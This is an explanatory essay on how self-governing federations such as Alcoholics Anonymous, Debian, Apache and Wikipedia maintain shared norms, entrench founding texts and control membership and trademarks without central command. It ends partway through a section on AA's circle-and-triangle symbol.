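# How federated self-governing movements keep their norms without central control

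## What these federations are

A federation is a set of self-governing groups that share a purpose, a name and some common services, but have no central body that can command them. Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), a worldwide fellowship whose members help one another stop drinking, is a much-studied example. Others are the online encyclopaedia Wikipedia, the Red Cross and Red Crescent, and the Apache Software Foundation and Debian, whose volunteers write free software. Unlike political federations such as Germany, these movements have no courts or police to enforce their rules.

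These federations have norms, meaning shared rules of conduct, written or unwritten, that members expect one another to follow. For example, an AA group turns down a gift from a well-meaning outsider, and a Wikipedia editor tries to write neutrally about a politician he dislikes. The federations also share a fear of capture, in which a funder, faction, employer or state gains lasting control of a movement's decisions or assets and turns it from its stated purpose.

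Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) has to maintain its norms without the power to give orders. According to its *Tradition Nine* (2022), a chapter that first appeared in 1953, no board, conference or committee in the movement "can issue a single directive to an A.A. member and make it stick". Groups tried expelling people, but the people came back. Staff at the New York office found that they could only make suggestions, so their letters used a stock formula telling recipients that they were free to handle the matter as they pleased, but that most experience in AA seemed to suggest a particular course.

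According to AA, the consequences of drinking take the place of punishment. It holds that a member who drops the programme will probably drink again and may die of it, and that a group that ignores the movement's principles will fall apart. The threat of relapse gives members a reason to keep working at sobriety, but it doesn't particularly deter a sober, energetic member from lending AA's name to a private clinic, since most of the harm from that falls on other people.

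### Alcoholics Anonymous from 1935 to 1955

AA began in Akron, Ohio, where Bill Wilson, a New York stockbroker whom members know as Bill W., met a surgeon named Bob Smith in May 1935. AA dates its founding from Smith's last drink, which it celebrates on 10 June, although White and Kurtz (2008), in *Twelve Defining Moments in the History of Alcoholics Anonymous*, think 17 June more likely. The two men's early followers met inside the Oxford Group, a Christian evangelical movement, and broke away between 1937 and 1939. In April 1939 they published a book, *Alcoholics Anonymous*, which set out the Twelve Steps, a programme of personal recovery. The book let people in distant towns start groups without meeting a founder, and White and Kurtz also credit it with keeping the programme intact as membership grew. The movement was poor, as John D. Rockefeller Jr. had declined to endow it, but a *Saturday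 Evening Post* article in March 1941 helped it grow from 2,000 members to 8,000 within the year.

The new groups quarrelled, and both sides tended to write to Bill W. for a ruling. Alcoholics Anonymous' *Markings* (2010), a newsletter from the movement's archives, reprints some of these letters. In March 1940 members in Washington, D.C., split over whether to elect a president and officers, and asked Bill W. to come and "get us straight once and for all". He replied that New York did not interfere in local affairs unless a plan threatened the work elsewhere. In May 1943 three members from the Worcester, Massachusetts, group complained of a domineering founder and asked headquarters to issue charters and a constitution. Bill W. answered that groups had tried many charters and none had worked, because somebody has to enforce a charter and "Alcoholics won't stand for enforcement".

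In February 1946, a Detroit committee announced that no local member had any standing with the New York office without a letter of authority from the committee. Bill W. refused to choose between the Detroit factions. The New York office would list both sets of groups and answer inquiries from both, as it would for any group that wanted a separate listing. The office controlled the directory through which newcomers found meetings, but it chose not to use that control against either faction.

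Bill W. drew twelve points from these letters and published them in April 1946 in the *Grapevine*, AA's magazine. He was also mindful of the Washingtonians, a society of reformed drinkers that had collapsed a century earlier over many of the same disputes. White and Kurtz report that he had read a 1945 article about them. Members did not welcome the points at first. Some spoke of "Bill's damned traditions", and some groups invited him to speak only if he promised not to mention them. The *Grapevine* then ran the points one at a time from December 1947 to November 1948, according to Alcoholics Anonymous' *The Beginnings of The Twelve Traditions*. AA's first international convention adopted them in Cleveland in July 1950. About 3,000 people attended, according to *AA Timeline*, a chronology that AA's Las Vegas Central Office reprints. AA had an estimated 96,000 members that year.

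The Traditions of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) are twelve principles for how its groups deal with members, money, one another and the outside world. The second relies on the "group conscience", AA's term for a decision a group reaches after discussion, usually by vote.

| Tradition | In plain words |
|---|---|
| 1 | The common welfare comes first, because each member's recovery depends on AA staying united. |
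| 2 | Final authority lies with a loving God, speaking through the group conscience; leaders serve and do not govern. |
| 3 | The only requirement for membership is a desire to stop drinking. |
| 4 | Each group runs its own affairs, except where it affects other groups or AA as a whole. |
| 5 | Each group has one main purpose, to carry AA's message to alcoholics who still suffer. |
| 6 | A group never endorses, finances or lends the AA name to an outside enterprise. |
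| 7 | Groups pay their own way and decline outside contributions. |
| 8 | Members never charge for helping another alcoholic, though AA offices may employ staff. |
| 9 | AA has no governing organisation, only boards and committees that answer to the people they serve. |
| 10 | AA has no opinion on outside issues, which keeps its name out of public controversy. |
| 11 | AA relies on attraction, not promotion, and members stay anonymous in press, radio and film. |
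| 12 | Anonymity reminds members to put principles before personalities. |

Alcoholics Anonymous Great Britain's *AA Traditions* describes the adopted points as "not specifically binding" on any group, but adds that an overwhelming majority of members accept them.

Smith learned in 1948 that he was dying, and Bill W. realised that the two founders were almost the only link between the groups and the trustees who managed the movement's common services. He wrote in an essay, reprinted in Alcoholics Anonymous Australia's *The Australian AA Service Manual*, that not one member in a thousand could have named those trustees. The remedy was the General Service Conference, a yearly meeting of elected delegates, which first met in New York from 19 to 22 April 1951. That meeting put off a number of decisions because only half the territories had sent delegates, according to a compendium of the Conference's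 decisions from Alcoholics Anonymous (2024). At a convention in St. Louis in July 1955, Bill W. read out a resolution naming the Conference the guardian of the Traditions and the founders' sole successor, and the crowd approved it with a roar.

AA keeps no membership rolls, so every figure for its size is an estimate. Alcoholics Anonymous' *Estimated Worldwide A.A. Individual and Group Membership* (2021) lists two men in 1935, 1,400 members in 50 groups in 1940, 96,475 in 3,527 groups in 1950, and 1,967,613 in 120,455 groups in 2021. About three-quarters of the 2021 total lived in the United States and Canada, according to Alcoholics Anonymous' *Estimates of A.A. Groups and Members* (2022). The totals are based on reports from listed groups, and AA uses an earlier year's number where no new one has arrived, so small changes mean little. AA attributed a drop of about 170,000 members between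 2020 and 2021 to a more accurate database. Figures from before and after 1992 are hard to compare because AA stopped guessing at numbers for countries that had not replied that year, according to AA Grapevine's *Individual and Group Membership* (1998). The newest estimate, in Alcoholics Anonymous Great Britain's *Survey 2025* (2026), is over two million members and more than 123,000 groups in about 180 countries.

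### Four other federations

The Apache Software Foundation is an American non-profit that hosts hundreds of open-source software projects, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. In each project, a committee of contributors decides what goes into the code and when to release it. The foundation supplies the licence, the servers and legal protection, and owns the project names.

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers assemble from many thousands of software packages. A maintainer or a small team looks after each package and has wide discretion over it. The whole project shares an archive from which users install the software, a statement of purpose called the Social Contract, and a constitution. Under the constitution, nobody is obliged to work for Debian, and developers may decline a task as long as they don't actively work against the project's rules.

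The volunteer editors of each Wikipedia language edition write and apply most of its policies, and the German edition's policies can differ a good deal from the English edition's. The editions share a name, software, a free licence and a few founding principles, including neutrality. They also depend on servers that the Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit, pays for and runs.

The Red Cross and Red Crescent movement consists mainly of National Societies, one per country, each with its own members, staff and budget. They share seven Fundamental Principles and an emblem that the Geneva Conventions protect. The movement also includes two international bodies. The International Committee of the Red Cross recognises new societies, and a federation coordinates the societies' relief work.

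Each of these four has a little more central authority than AA. Apache's board can close a project, and the Wikimedia Foundation can lock an editor out of its sites. These powers allow the centre to take back a name, an account or a place on the servers, but not to make a volunteer write code or an editor fix an article. It is probably best to treat "no centre able to command" as a matter of degree, and to ask which shared asset each movement's centre holds and what a group would lose without it.

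### The collective-action problem

Even members who all want a norm to survive may fail to keep it. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a benefit reaches everyone in a group whether or not they helped produce it, each member has a reason to leave the effort to others, and a large group can end up with nobody producing it.

Suppose a hundred local groups share a trusted name. One of them could raise $1,000 by soliciting the public under that name, but every group, including that one, would lose $50 worth of trust. The soliciting group would gain $950 overall, while the movement would lose $5,000 in trust for $1,000 in cash. If all hundred groups reason the same way, each collects $1,000 and loses $5,000. In general, if soliciting earns one group g and makes each of the n groups lose d, that group gains while the movement as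 a whole loses whenever g is larger than d but smaller than n times d. Growth makes the problem worse because a larger n widens that range.

Olson saw two ways to get members of a large group to contribute. The group can coerce them, as with taxes, or offer what he called selective incentives, which are benefits that go only to those who do their part. A federation has little power to coerce, but it may have a fair amount to offer, such as a listing in the directory, use of the name, and the company of other members.

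In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had kept a shared resource going for generations without state control or division into private plots. Many economists had assumed that people sharing a pasture or a fishery would ruin it without one or the other. Ostrom identified eight design principles that the lasting communities had in common.

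1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows who may use the resource. In the Swiss village of Törbel, an outsider who bought land did not thereby gain a right to the common pasture.
2. Rules that fit local conditions. A Törbel villager could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter.
3. A say for the people under the rules. Farmers in the Philippine irrigation societies called *zanjeras* make their own rules and choose their own officers.
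4. Monitoring by the users, or by people who answer to them. Japanese villages appointed guards from among the villagers to patrol the common land.
5. Graduated sanctions, penalties that start mild and grow with repeated or serious breaches. A guard in one of those villages might settle a small offence for some sake, while a persistent offender could lose access to the commons.
6. Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes. In Valencia, Spain, officials whom the irrigators elect hold a water court every Thursday outside the cathedral.
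7. Outside authorities that let the users organise. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who allotted fishing spots by drawing lots, lodged the agreed list with the mayor and the local police.
8. Nested layers in larger systems. Several *zanjeras* maintain one dam together, and each looks after its own canals.

These were mostly small resources, and the users lived beside them and could see who was cheating. It is harder to see who is damaging a shared reputation. AA also fits only part of the list. Its groups make their own decisions and send delegates upwards, in line with the third and eighth principles, but it has no monitors or scale of penalties, and anybody can cross its boundary. Bill W. (2016) wrote in *A.A. Tradition How It Developed*, a pamphlet that collects his articles from the 1940s and 1950s, that a newcomer signs nothing and "joins us on his own say-so". Either AA has found substitutes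 for the missing principles or a fellowship of this kind can manage without them.

### Open-weight models, licences, hubs and forks

People who build and share open-weight AI models face the same problem with even less central control. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A licence sets out what recipients may legally do with the model, and some licences include use restrictions, which forbid uses such as surveillance. Developers usually publish through a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai where people upload and download models.

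A fork is a copy of a project that continues under different people and usually under a different name. Open-source licences permit forking, so dissenters can always leave and take the work with them. AA has a rough equivalent. White and Kurtz quote the members' adage that a new meeting needs only a resentment and a coffee pot. But AA's dissenters generally stay inside AA and keep the name, while a software fork normally has to give up the name and whatever trust goes with it. A hub that takes down a model's page cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

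### Survivorship bias

People study these movements because they lasted, so crediting their survival to their habits risks survivorship bias. White and Kurtz list survival first among the reasons AA is the benchmark for mutual-aid groups. They also name predecessors that are now little remembered, including the Ribbon Reform Clubs, the Keeley Leagues and the United Order of Ex-Boozers. The Washingtonians gained more than 400,000 members by the early 1840s and then declined fast.

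White and Kurtz credit the Traditions with steering AA around the problems that had plagued such societies, including centralised power, charismatic leaders, money and property. They may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Bill W. wrote the Traditions after reading about how the Washingtonians failed, so the match between the rules and that failure doesn't prove that the rules work. AA also formally adopted the Traditions only in 1950, after its membership had grown almost seventyfold in a decade by its own estimates. The book, the magazine coverage and the need of people with nowhere else to go could account for much of that growth. A proper test would need to include societies that failed despite having similar rules, but failed societies seldom leave good archives.

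Ostrom's evidence is better in this respect, because she compared commons that had endured with ones that had failed or were struggling. For AA, the most useful evidence probably comes from methods its groups tried and gave up, such as charters and expulsions, because the rule changed while the movement, its members and its purpose stayed much the same. But most of what survives about those trials is the founder's account, and he had already concluded that enforcement was hopeless.

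## Writing down the purpose and making it hard to change

Once a movement has a trusted name, its members keep thinking of good causes to use it for. According to Alcoholics Anonymous' *Tradition Six* (2022), many members in AA's early years thought the groups could go into business and finance almost anything in the field of alcoholism. Because hospitals disliked alcoholics, members dreamed of building their own hospital chain. They also felt obliged to put the AA name behind any deserving cause.

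Traditions Five and Six of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) let a group turn down a project such as running a hospital without debating its merits. The fifth gives every group one primary purpose, carrying AA's message to alcoholics who still suffer, and the sixth keeps AA's name and money out of everything else. A hospital is hard to oppose on its merits, and members would probably disagree about whether the town needs one and whether the money will last. Under the Traditions, a member only has to notice that running a hospital is a different activity from carrying the message. AA's short summary of the sixth Tradition, in *Twelve Steps and Twelve Traditions*, rules out lending the name to related ventures "no matter how much good they may be doing".

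The purpose has to be narrow to settle disputes about which projects to take on. If Alcoholics Anonymous existed to "help alcoholics", a hospital, a school course and a campaign for higher liquor taxes would all qualify, and members would have to debate each one.

Members can live with the rule partly because a refused project can go ahead under another name. The long form of the Traditions, which Alcoholics Anonymous Australia reprints, recommends incorporating clubs and hospitals separately so that the groups can drop them if necessary. The people who pay for such a venture run it. Applying the rule still takes some judgement. AA members may manage a club, but a hospital should stay well outside AA. A group may cooperate with anyone as long as it stops short of affiliation or endorsement, and members can easily disagree about where that line falls.

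Debian's Social Contract (2022) does the same for software. Its first promise is that Debian "will remain 100% free", where "free" refers to what people may do with a program, not its price. Ten guidelines turn the promise into tests of a program's licence. For instance, the licence must let people modify the program and pass it on, and must not bar its use in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. A developer can therefore reject a program because of its licence, however good the program is. The same test would exclude an AI model whose licence restricts how it may be used.

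Debian's archive also has separate areas for works that don't meet its guidelines. These works are not part of the Debian system, but the project still hosts them and tracks their bugs.

### Rules taken from failures

Bill W. based AA's rules on the troubles groups had reported to its New York office. The long form of the Traditions opens with the words "Our AA experience has taught us that", and its warnings about property, money and authority refer to quarrels members had already had. He took the same approach in the Twelve Concepts (1962), which explain how AA's common services fit together. He wanted to record the reasons for each arrangement because he expected every new set of officers to try innovations that repeated old mistakes. He suggested labelling any far-reaching change "experimental" for a while. If AA then adopted it, it would go in a separate section of the manual, so that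 later workers could still read the original and see what had happened and why.

A rule based on a remembered failure is easier to defend than one devised in advance. But rules based on past failures cover only the kinds of trouble that have already happened, and they depend on who reports it. Groups in difficulty wrote to headquarters for help, while a group that ran a clubhouse without trouble had little reason to write. Bill W. may therefore have overestimated the danger of some practices.

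Bruce Perens drafted Debian's Social Contract, and other developers refined it during a month of email discussion in June 1997. The constitution followed in 1998. One developer recalled in Debian's *what is the rationale for the amount of quorum?* (2003) that the constitution "tried to approximate existing practice".

### How many people must agree to a change

A rule is entrenched if changing it takes a much larger majority than an ordinary decision does. Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) entrenches only its core texts. Bill W. pointed out that AA could easily amend most of the charter of its yearly General Service Conference. But the Conference cannot by itself change the Traditions or Article 12 of that charter, which limits the Conference's own conduct (Alcoholics Anonymous, 2024). Changing those, or the Twelve Steps, requires the written consent of three quarters of AA's groups.

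AA's documents differ on which groups count toward the three quarters needed to approve a change. first164's *Three-quarters of all AA groups?* (2024), a post on a blog about AA's principles and procedures, quotes a passage in both the North American and British manuals that counts only listed groups "who would actually vote on any such proposals" and allows six months for deliberation. The post also quotes a stricter clause that requires three quarters of all registered groups worldwide. first164's *Concept XII* (2020) argues for the looser reading and says that few members understand it.

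AA has about 123,000 groups, so the strict reading requires about 92,250 written consents, and a group that doesn't reply counts as a no. If one group in ten votes, the looser reading requires only 9,225. The strict reading would probably make the text impossible to change, since AA cannot get even a yearly membership figure from every country.

Debian requires a 3 to 1 majority to change its constitution or its two Foundation Documents, the Social Contract and its free software guidelines. The original constitution's clause on changing such documents was unclear. *Constitutional amendment*, a Debian proposal to clarify it, reported "two wildly different interpretations" of the clause and was meant to protect the founding documents from hasty changes.

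Debian's constitution (2022) sets out how to count the votes. Every ballot includes a default option, "None of the above", and voters rank the options in order of preference. Let V(A,D) be the number of voters who rank proposal A above the default D, and V(D,A) the number who rank the default higher. A proposal to change a founding document survives only if

V(A,D) ≥ 3 × V(D,A).

This is three quarters of the voters who express a preference between the two, the same fraction AA uses. If several proposals survive, the winner is normally the one that beats each of the others head to head.

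Each proposal must also reach a quorum, a minimum number of voters who rank it above the default. The constitution defines a quantity Q as half the square root of the number of developers, N, and sets the quorum at 3Q. For 1,000 developers:

- Q = √1,000 / 2 ≈ 31.62 / 2 ≈ 15.81
- 3Q ≈ 47.43, so a proposal needs 48 votes.

With 4,000 developers the quorum would be 95, so quadrupling the number of developers only about doubles the votes needed. The developer who explained the formula in 2003 said that as Debian grew, a smaller share of members had taken part in each decision. A fixed percentage would have become harder to reach.

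Together, the two tests stop a narrow majority from forcing through a change that many developers oppose, but they still allow a small group to rewrite the Social Contract if few others care. In a project of 1,000 developers, 48 votes in favour and 16 against would be enough. The process would also be quick, since discussion normally lasts two to three weeks and voting another two.

Developers have met the 3 to 1 requirement several times. In January 2022 they amended the constitution's voting procedure by 180 votes to 24 (Debian, 2022). They have changed the Social Contract twice since 1997. Debian's *General Resolution* records that the first change, in 2004, was proposed as "editorial" amendments. But Debian had originally promised to keep the distribution "entirely free software" (Debian, 1997), and it now promises that "the Debian system and all its components" will be free. The newer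 wording more clearly covers more than programs, such as manuals.

### What entrenchment costs

The most persistent argument within AA about its own text is over religion. Six of the Twelve Steps refer to God or to "a power greater than ourselves", and the eleventh prescribes prayer. The second Tradition names a loving God as the ultimate authority. Yet under the long form of the third Tradition, membership should never depend on conformity. An atheist can join AA without believing any of this, but its programme of recovery assumes belief.

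AA members who want secular wording would fail to change the text even if 74% of the voting groups agreed with them. AA adopted the Traditions far more easily, at its 1950 convention. The people there represented a much smaller and mostly American movement, but their wording now applies to groups all over the world.

Most dissenters have reinterpreted the text instead. The phrase "God as we understood Him" allows many interpretations, and Bill W. told newcomers in his essay on the second Step that they could treat AA itself as their higher power. Others have rewritten the Steps for their own meetings, which led to a long dispute between agnostic groups in Toronto and the local AA office.

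The entrenched wording also affects people outside AA. Marijuana Anonymous, a separate fellowship, uses an adapted version of the Steps. Its *How Do We Make Changes to the Twelve Steps, Twelve Traditions* requires three quarters of the groups and meetings that return votes to approve a change, and the fellowship must then ask AA for permission.

AA has avoided a worldwide vote on God, which could have split many groups. But it is hard to say whether that stability outweighs this drawback, because nobody knows how many alcoholics came to one meeting, heard the prayers and never returned.

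Another drawback is that people may work around an entrenched text instead of changing it. Debian nearly did this in 2022 with firmware, the small programs that devices such as Wi-Fi cards need to run. Much of it fails Debian's guidelines, so the official installer left it out. As a result, sound did not work on some computers, and blind users could not hear the spoken instructions, according to a mailing-list message from Debian (2022). In its Social Contract, Debian had promised both to stay free and to serve its users, and the two promises conflicted over firmware.

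Developers disagreed about whether adding the firmware required a change to the Social Contract. Debian's *General Resolution* (2022) lists two proposals with the same practical plan, a single installer that included the firmware. One left the contract unchanged and needed a simple majority. The other added a sentence to the contract and needed a 3 to 1 majority. The first got 264 votes to 91 against the default option, a ratio of 2.9 to 1, which would have just missed the higher threshold. The second got 289 to 63, and voters preferred it to the first by 229 to 72. Debian's entrenchment held because most voters wanted the written promise to match what the project did, even though the rules would have let them choose the proposal that needed only a simple majority.

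Entrenchment is especially risky when the facts are changing quickly. In August 2026 Debian's developers voted on a proposal by a fellow developer, Matthias Geiger, to add a ban on contributions written with large language models. Geiger argued that the Social Contract already ruled them out and that a new clause would remove any doubt. He admitted that enforcement might be difficult but said he trusted the community to comply in good faith. The proposal lost by 144 to 257, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), so it would have failed under a simple majority too. The winning option was an ordinary statement that holds contributors responsible for whatever they submit, with or without AI. It also allows the project's position to change without another vote. If Geiger's clause had passed, its opponents would have needed a 3 to 1 majority to remove it, even if the tools had greatly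 improved.

### Whether written rules change behaviour

The best data on this question come from the Apache Incubator, the programme through which new software projects join Apache. Volunteer mentors teach each project Apache's rules, and the project eventually graduates or retires. Most discussion happens on public mailing lists, so researchers can compare what the rules require with what developers talk about.

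In *Do We Run How We Say We Run?*, Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues (2023) studied 208 of these projects. They collected 234 policies from Apache's documents and split them into 422 rules. They also broke 723,863 developer emails into about two million short descriptions of activity, such as calling a vote on a release, and used software to group them by topic. About 493,000 descriptions fell under 42 topics that Apache's rules also covered. Developers barely mentioned 106 of the 422 rules.

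The researchers wanted to know how far projects had internalised Apache's policies, meaning how closely their routine activities followed them. A language model compared each description with every rule on the same topic and scored the similarity from 0 to 1. The highest score became the measure of internalisation. For instance, a developer who announced a 72-hour vote would score high against a rule that required one. But because the score measures wording, it would not detect developers who obeyed a rule without discussing it, and someone who quoted a rule to complain about it might score well.

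Developers did not spend noticeably more time on the topics with the most rules, and the correlation of 0.23 could easily be due to chance. But their wording on those topics was closer to Apache's, with a correlation of 0.74. Part of the higher correlation may come from the method, because a topic with thirty rules offers more chances of a close match than a topic with three.

The link with success was weak. After allowing for each project's size, activity and time in the Incubator, Chakraborti and colleagues found that neither the amount of activity nor the degree of internalisation predicted graduation in the five most heavily regulated topics. A few other topics showed a link. Projects graduated more often if they spent more time handling patches (proposed code changes) or if their discussions of voting stayed close to Apache's rules, and less often if they spent more time on their reports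 to the Incubator.

Reporting is probably linked to failure because the Incubator asks struggling projects to report more often. In some cases the reporting may also add to the trouble, since a small project called Apache Gossip struggled with it and eventually retired. The outcome probably explains two other correlations as well, because projects about to graduate discussed the graduation rules, and a rule about project wikis applied only after a vote to retire. These two links disappeared when the researchers removed the 34 policies that applied at or after the end of incubation, but the links with patches, voting and reporting remained. The researchers had started with 89 possible predictors and only 208 projects, so some of the remaining links could still be due to chance.

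An earlier study of the Incubator seems more favourable to rules. In *Open Source Software Sustainability*, Yin, Chakraborti and colleagues (2022) looked at 253 projects, 204 graduated and 49 retired. They trained a program to find sentences that required, permitted or advised something. It flagged 313,140 sentences in 1.2 million emails, though in a test about a third of its flags were wrong. Graduated projects had more flagged sentences than retired ones, whether the sender was a mentor, an established developer or an occasional contributor.

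However, that comparison used raw counts, and graduated projects were larger and sent more email about everything, so they would have talked more about rules even if the rules made no difference. The later study accounted for project size and found a much weaker link. Both studies used the same email archive, so they are not independent tests.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether talk about rules came before changes in how people worked. They used Granger tests, which check whether the past values of one series improve a forecast of another beyond what the second series' own past allows. For example, the amount of rule talk from mentors in one month might help predict how many files developers change later. They ran 72 of these tests, each using the two previous months, and 31 were significant.

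A Granger test can show that one thing tends to come before another, but something else may be causing both. An approaching release could prompt talk about voting rules in one month and a burst of coding in the next. The test also doesn't show the size of an effect, or even whether it is positive or negative. Of the 31 links, 16 appeared among the retired projects and 15 among the graduates, so they were about as common in projects that failed as in those that succeeded.

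One of the paper's case studies shows more convincingly how a rule might help. In July 2011 a project called HCatalog was preparing to vote on its first release, which the Incubator's leaders would also have to approve. Developers checked the installation process and found missing files and features. They fixed some of the problems and added release notes before approving it. The vote gave them a reason to check, although careful developers might have done so anyway.

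All these projects had the same rulebook, so neither study could compare projects that had rules with projects that had none. *Multi-Ecosystem Modeling of OSS Project Sustainability* (Ashok, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also included projects from two other foundations, Eclipse and OSGeo, and projects outside any foundation. Its models used records of how developers communicated and worked on code, and could forecast which projects would last, even across foundations. This suggests the details of a rulebook may matter less than whether people keep contributing. But projects choose which foundation to join, and foundations choose which projects to accept, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rules. Apache could learn more by introducing a new rule for a random half of its incoming projects and comparing the two halves a few years later.

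Wikipedia provides evidence of how long early norms last. In *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, Heaberlin and DeDeo (2016) mapped 1,976 pages about norms on the English Wikipedia and the 17,235 links between them. They measured each page's importance by the chance that a reader who mostly followed links at random would land on it. All of the top twenty pages existed by the end of 2006, and most dated from before 2004, when Wikipedia had less than 3% of its peak number of active editors. The top page, on neutrality, dates from December 2001. The correlation between a page's importance in 2001 and its importance in 2015 was 0.87.

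Wikipedia's editors can rewrite most of these pages by ordinary consensus, with no fixed supermajority. Early norms can evidently stay prominent without a formal threshold, so AA's Traditions might have lasted without one too. But the study measured links, and a page can keep its links while editors change its text or ignore its advice. Many old pages also remained obscure, so being early did not guarantee importance.

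Heaberlin and DeDeo offer several explanations for the pattern. The first editors may simply have chosen good rules, or they may have kept enough power to protect the ones that suited them. People may also have joined Wikipedia because they already agreed with its norms. Debian deliberately selects members who agree with its norms. According to the Debian Handbook, applicants must show that they support the founding documents, which rarely change because they have wide support. Some of that support must come from the admission process. If a written purpose works mainly by attracting people who already agree with it, it will have much less effect on people who never had to join, such as those who only download the software.

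## Deciding who belongs and who may use the name

A federation that cannot command its groups can still decide who counts as a member and who may use its name. AA and the large software projects have made nearly opposite choices about membership.

### Members by their own word

Anyone who wants to stop drinking is a member of AA as soon as they say they are. There are no dues or fees, according to AA's Preamble, a short statement that many groups read aloud at meetings (reprinted in A.A. World Services' *A Brief History of the Big Book*, 2014).

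Early AA groups were much stricter about who could join. Bill W. recalled in his essay on the third Tradition that headquarters once asked the groups for their membership rules. He wrote that if every group had applied all of these rules, nobody could have joined AA.

AA originally required newcomers to have an "honest" desire to stop drinking, but it had no one to judge whether they were honest. It dropped the word from the Traditions, and in 1958 its General Service Conference discussed dropping it from the Preamble too. The delegates accepted the deletion as part of the movement's evolution, according to *April 23 in AA History* (2026).

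This boundary protects drinkers whom a committee would have turned away, but it also leaves a group unable to stop a troublesome person from calling himself a member. It still excludes some people, such as a heroin user who doesn't drink, from closed meetings. *A Narrative Timeline of AA History* (Arthur S., 2014) records that in 2003 the Conference approved wording for several pamphlets which says that anyone may attend AA's open meetings, while closed meetings are only for people with a drinking problem.

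The Washingtonians had no such limit. Any man could join by signing a pledge of abstinence, and by the society's peak in 1843 its teetotallers, temperance campaigners and adolescents far outnumbered its drunkards. The new members cared more about banning alcohol than about reforming drinkers. Arthur S. blames the society's decline mainly on this change in membership and the loss of purpose that came with it. He admires AA's Traditions, so this explanation fits his views, but it is plausible. If people admit themselves, the requirement has to be narrow enough that those who meet it want the same thing.

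### Rights earned by work

Anyone may use Debian, report a bug or send in a fix. A full Debian developer can do far more, because software that he uploads may end up running with complete control over other people's computers. He also gets a vote. Debian therefore checks applicants in stages:

1. The applicant contributes first, often by preparing packages that an existing developer inspects and uploads.
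2. A developer who knows the work recommends the applicant.
3. Developers who have checked the applicant's identity, usually in person, sign his cryptographic key. The key lets Debian trace later uploads to him.
4. The applicant accepts the Social Contract and answers questions about Debian's philosophy and procedures. A volunteer called an application manager asks them.
5. The application manager tests the skills the applicant will need, such as repairing a faulty package.
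6. Debian's account managers review the file and decide.

Debian also has an intermediate status, Debian Maintainer, which lets someone upload particular packages but not vote. In 2010 the developers voted to open full membership, without upload rights, to translators, writers and other contributors who don't package software.

The process protects the archive and selects people who already agree with the founding documents (see the previous section). It also shuts out everyone with a different kind of stake in Debian. A hospital that has run its servers on Debian for twenty years has no vote, and neither does a good programmer who cannot spare the months of unpaid work the process requires.

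Apache draws one boundary around people and another around projects. It encourages projects to admit steady contributors as committers, who can change the code directly, but leaves the method to each project, as Chakraborti and colleagues note. For whole projects it has the Incubator, which first reviews a proposal from each candidate. A project then typically spends one to three years there. Chakraborti and colleagues list three main tests for graduation:

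- The project has made at least two releases.
- The releases comply with the Apache licence.
- The committers come from at least three separate entities, such as companies or research groups.

A project that passes becomes a top-level project with its own management committee. One that fails can stay in the Incubator longer or retire, which means leaving without Apache's continued support.

Two releases show that the group can finish something and agree to publish it. Licence compliance protects the people who build on the code later. The third test is a defence against capture, since a project staffed by one company may collapse when that company loses interest. The defence is fairly weak, because a project with ten committers would pass even if eight of them worked for one employer and the other two worked for two different ones.

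The test can also shut out good software. If six engineers at one firm wrote an excellent database that nobody elsewhere had time to work on, Apache would not graduate it. Luck may matter too. Chakraborti and colleagues cite earlier work by one of their co-authors, Curtis Atkisson, which found that a project's odds of graduating were correlated with who mentored it. Good mentors may help projects succeed, or they may choose promising ones.

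The Eclipse Foundation, another home for open-source projects, admits projects in a similar way. According to Ashok and colleagues, a project goes through a formal proposal review and then usually spends one to two years in incubation. It has to clear its code legally, attract a range of contributors, publish releases that meet Eclipse's standards and show that it can govern itself. It then becomes "mature" and can later move to top-level status, though an exceptional project may skip the middle stage. Eclipse archives projects that fail. Apache requires decisions to be made on mailing lists, while Eclipse accepts any open channel.

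Ashok and colleagues found that 76% of finished Apache projects had graduated (223 graduated and 69 retired), compared with 51% at Eclipse (194 graduated and 183 retired). The data used in their forecasting models give the opposite impression because they include only projects with recoverable coding records. This excluded 164 of Eclipse's 183 retired projects, so 88% of the remaining Eclipse projects had graduated. Even the full counts don't show that Eclipse is stricter, since it may accept riskier projects. Retirement also isn't always a failure, because some software has served its purpose.

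### Copying the work without the name

None of these boundaries stops an outsider from taking the work. An open-source licence gives everyone the same rights over the code. Robertson (2026) points out in *What does an open source license decide, and what doesn't it?* that such a licence doesn't give anyone a vote, an account or a claim on the project's name. She is a longtime WordPress contributor and discloses that her employer competes with a company involved in that project's disputes, but this part of her argument is uncontroversial. The Apache licence doesn't grant permission to use Apache's trademarks, except in ordinary descriptions of where the code came from.

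A trademark identifies who stands behind a product, and its owner can stop others from using it in ways that confuse people. A federation can therefore let anyone copy its code and still keep some control. Under Apache's trademark policy, a company may say its product works with Apache Kafka, a program for moving data between systems, but may not call its own modified version "Apache Kafka". Apache owns the names on behalf of its projects, and each project's committee is supposed to watch for misuse. Projects in the Incubator must label their releases "incubating" so users don't mistake them for established Apache software.

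Debian has itself been subject to such a rule. In 2006 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, objected to Debian shipping a modified Firefox under that name without the official logo. Debian considered the logo's licence unfree and wanted to make its own security fixes without Mozilla's approval. It renamed its version Iceweasel and kept that name for about ten years. Mozilla could not have stopped Debian from changing the code, but it could make users aware that somebody else had changed it.

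### AA gives up its symbol

AA adopted a triangle inside a circle at its 1955 convention in St. Louis and registered it as a trademark that year. By the mid-1980s novelty makers, publishers and a few treatment centres were using it too. Members complained that this tied AA to outside businesses, which the sixth Tradition forbids. A.A. World Services, the movement's publishing company, began contacting the users in 1986. It reached about 170 and sued two, settling both cases early, according to AA Grapevine's *Whatever Happened to the Circle and Triangle?* (1993).

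Many members wanted the symbol on the medallions they collect to mark their time sober. If AA stopped outsiders from making the medallions, members would expect AA to make or license them itself, but the company's directors thought that selling medallions had nothing to do with carrying the message.

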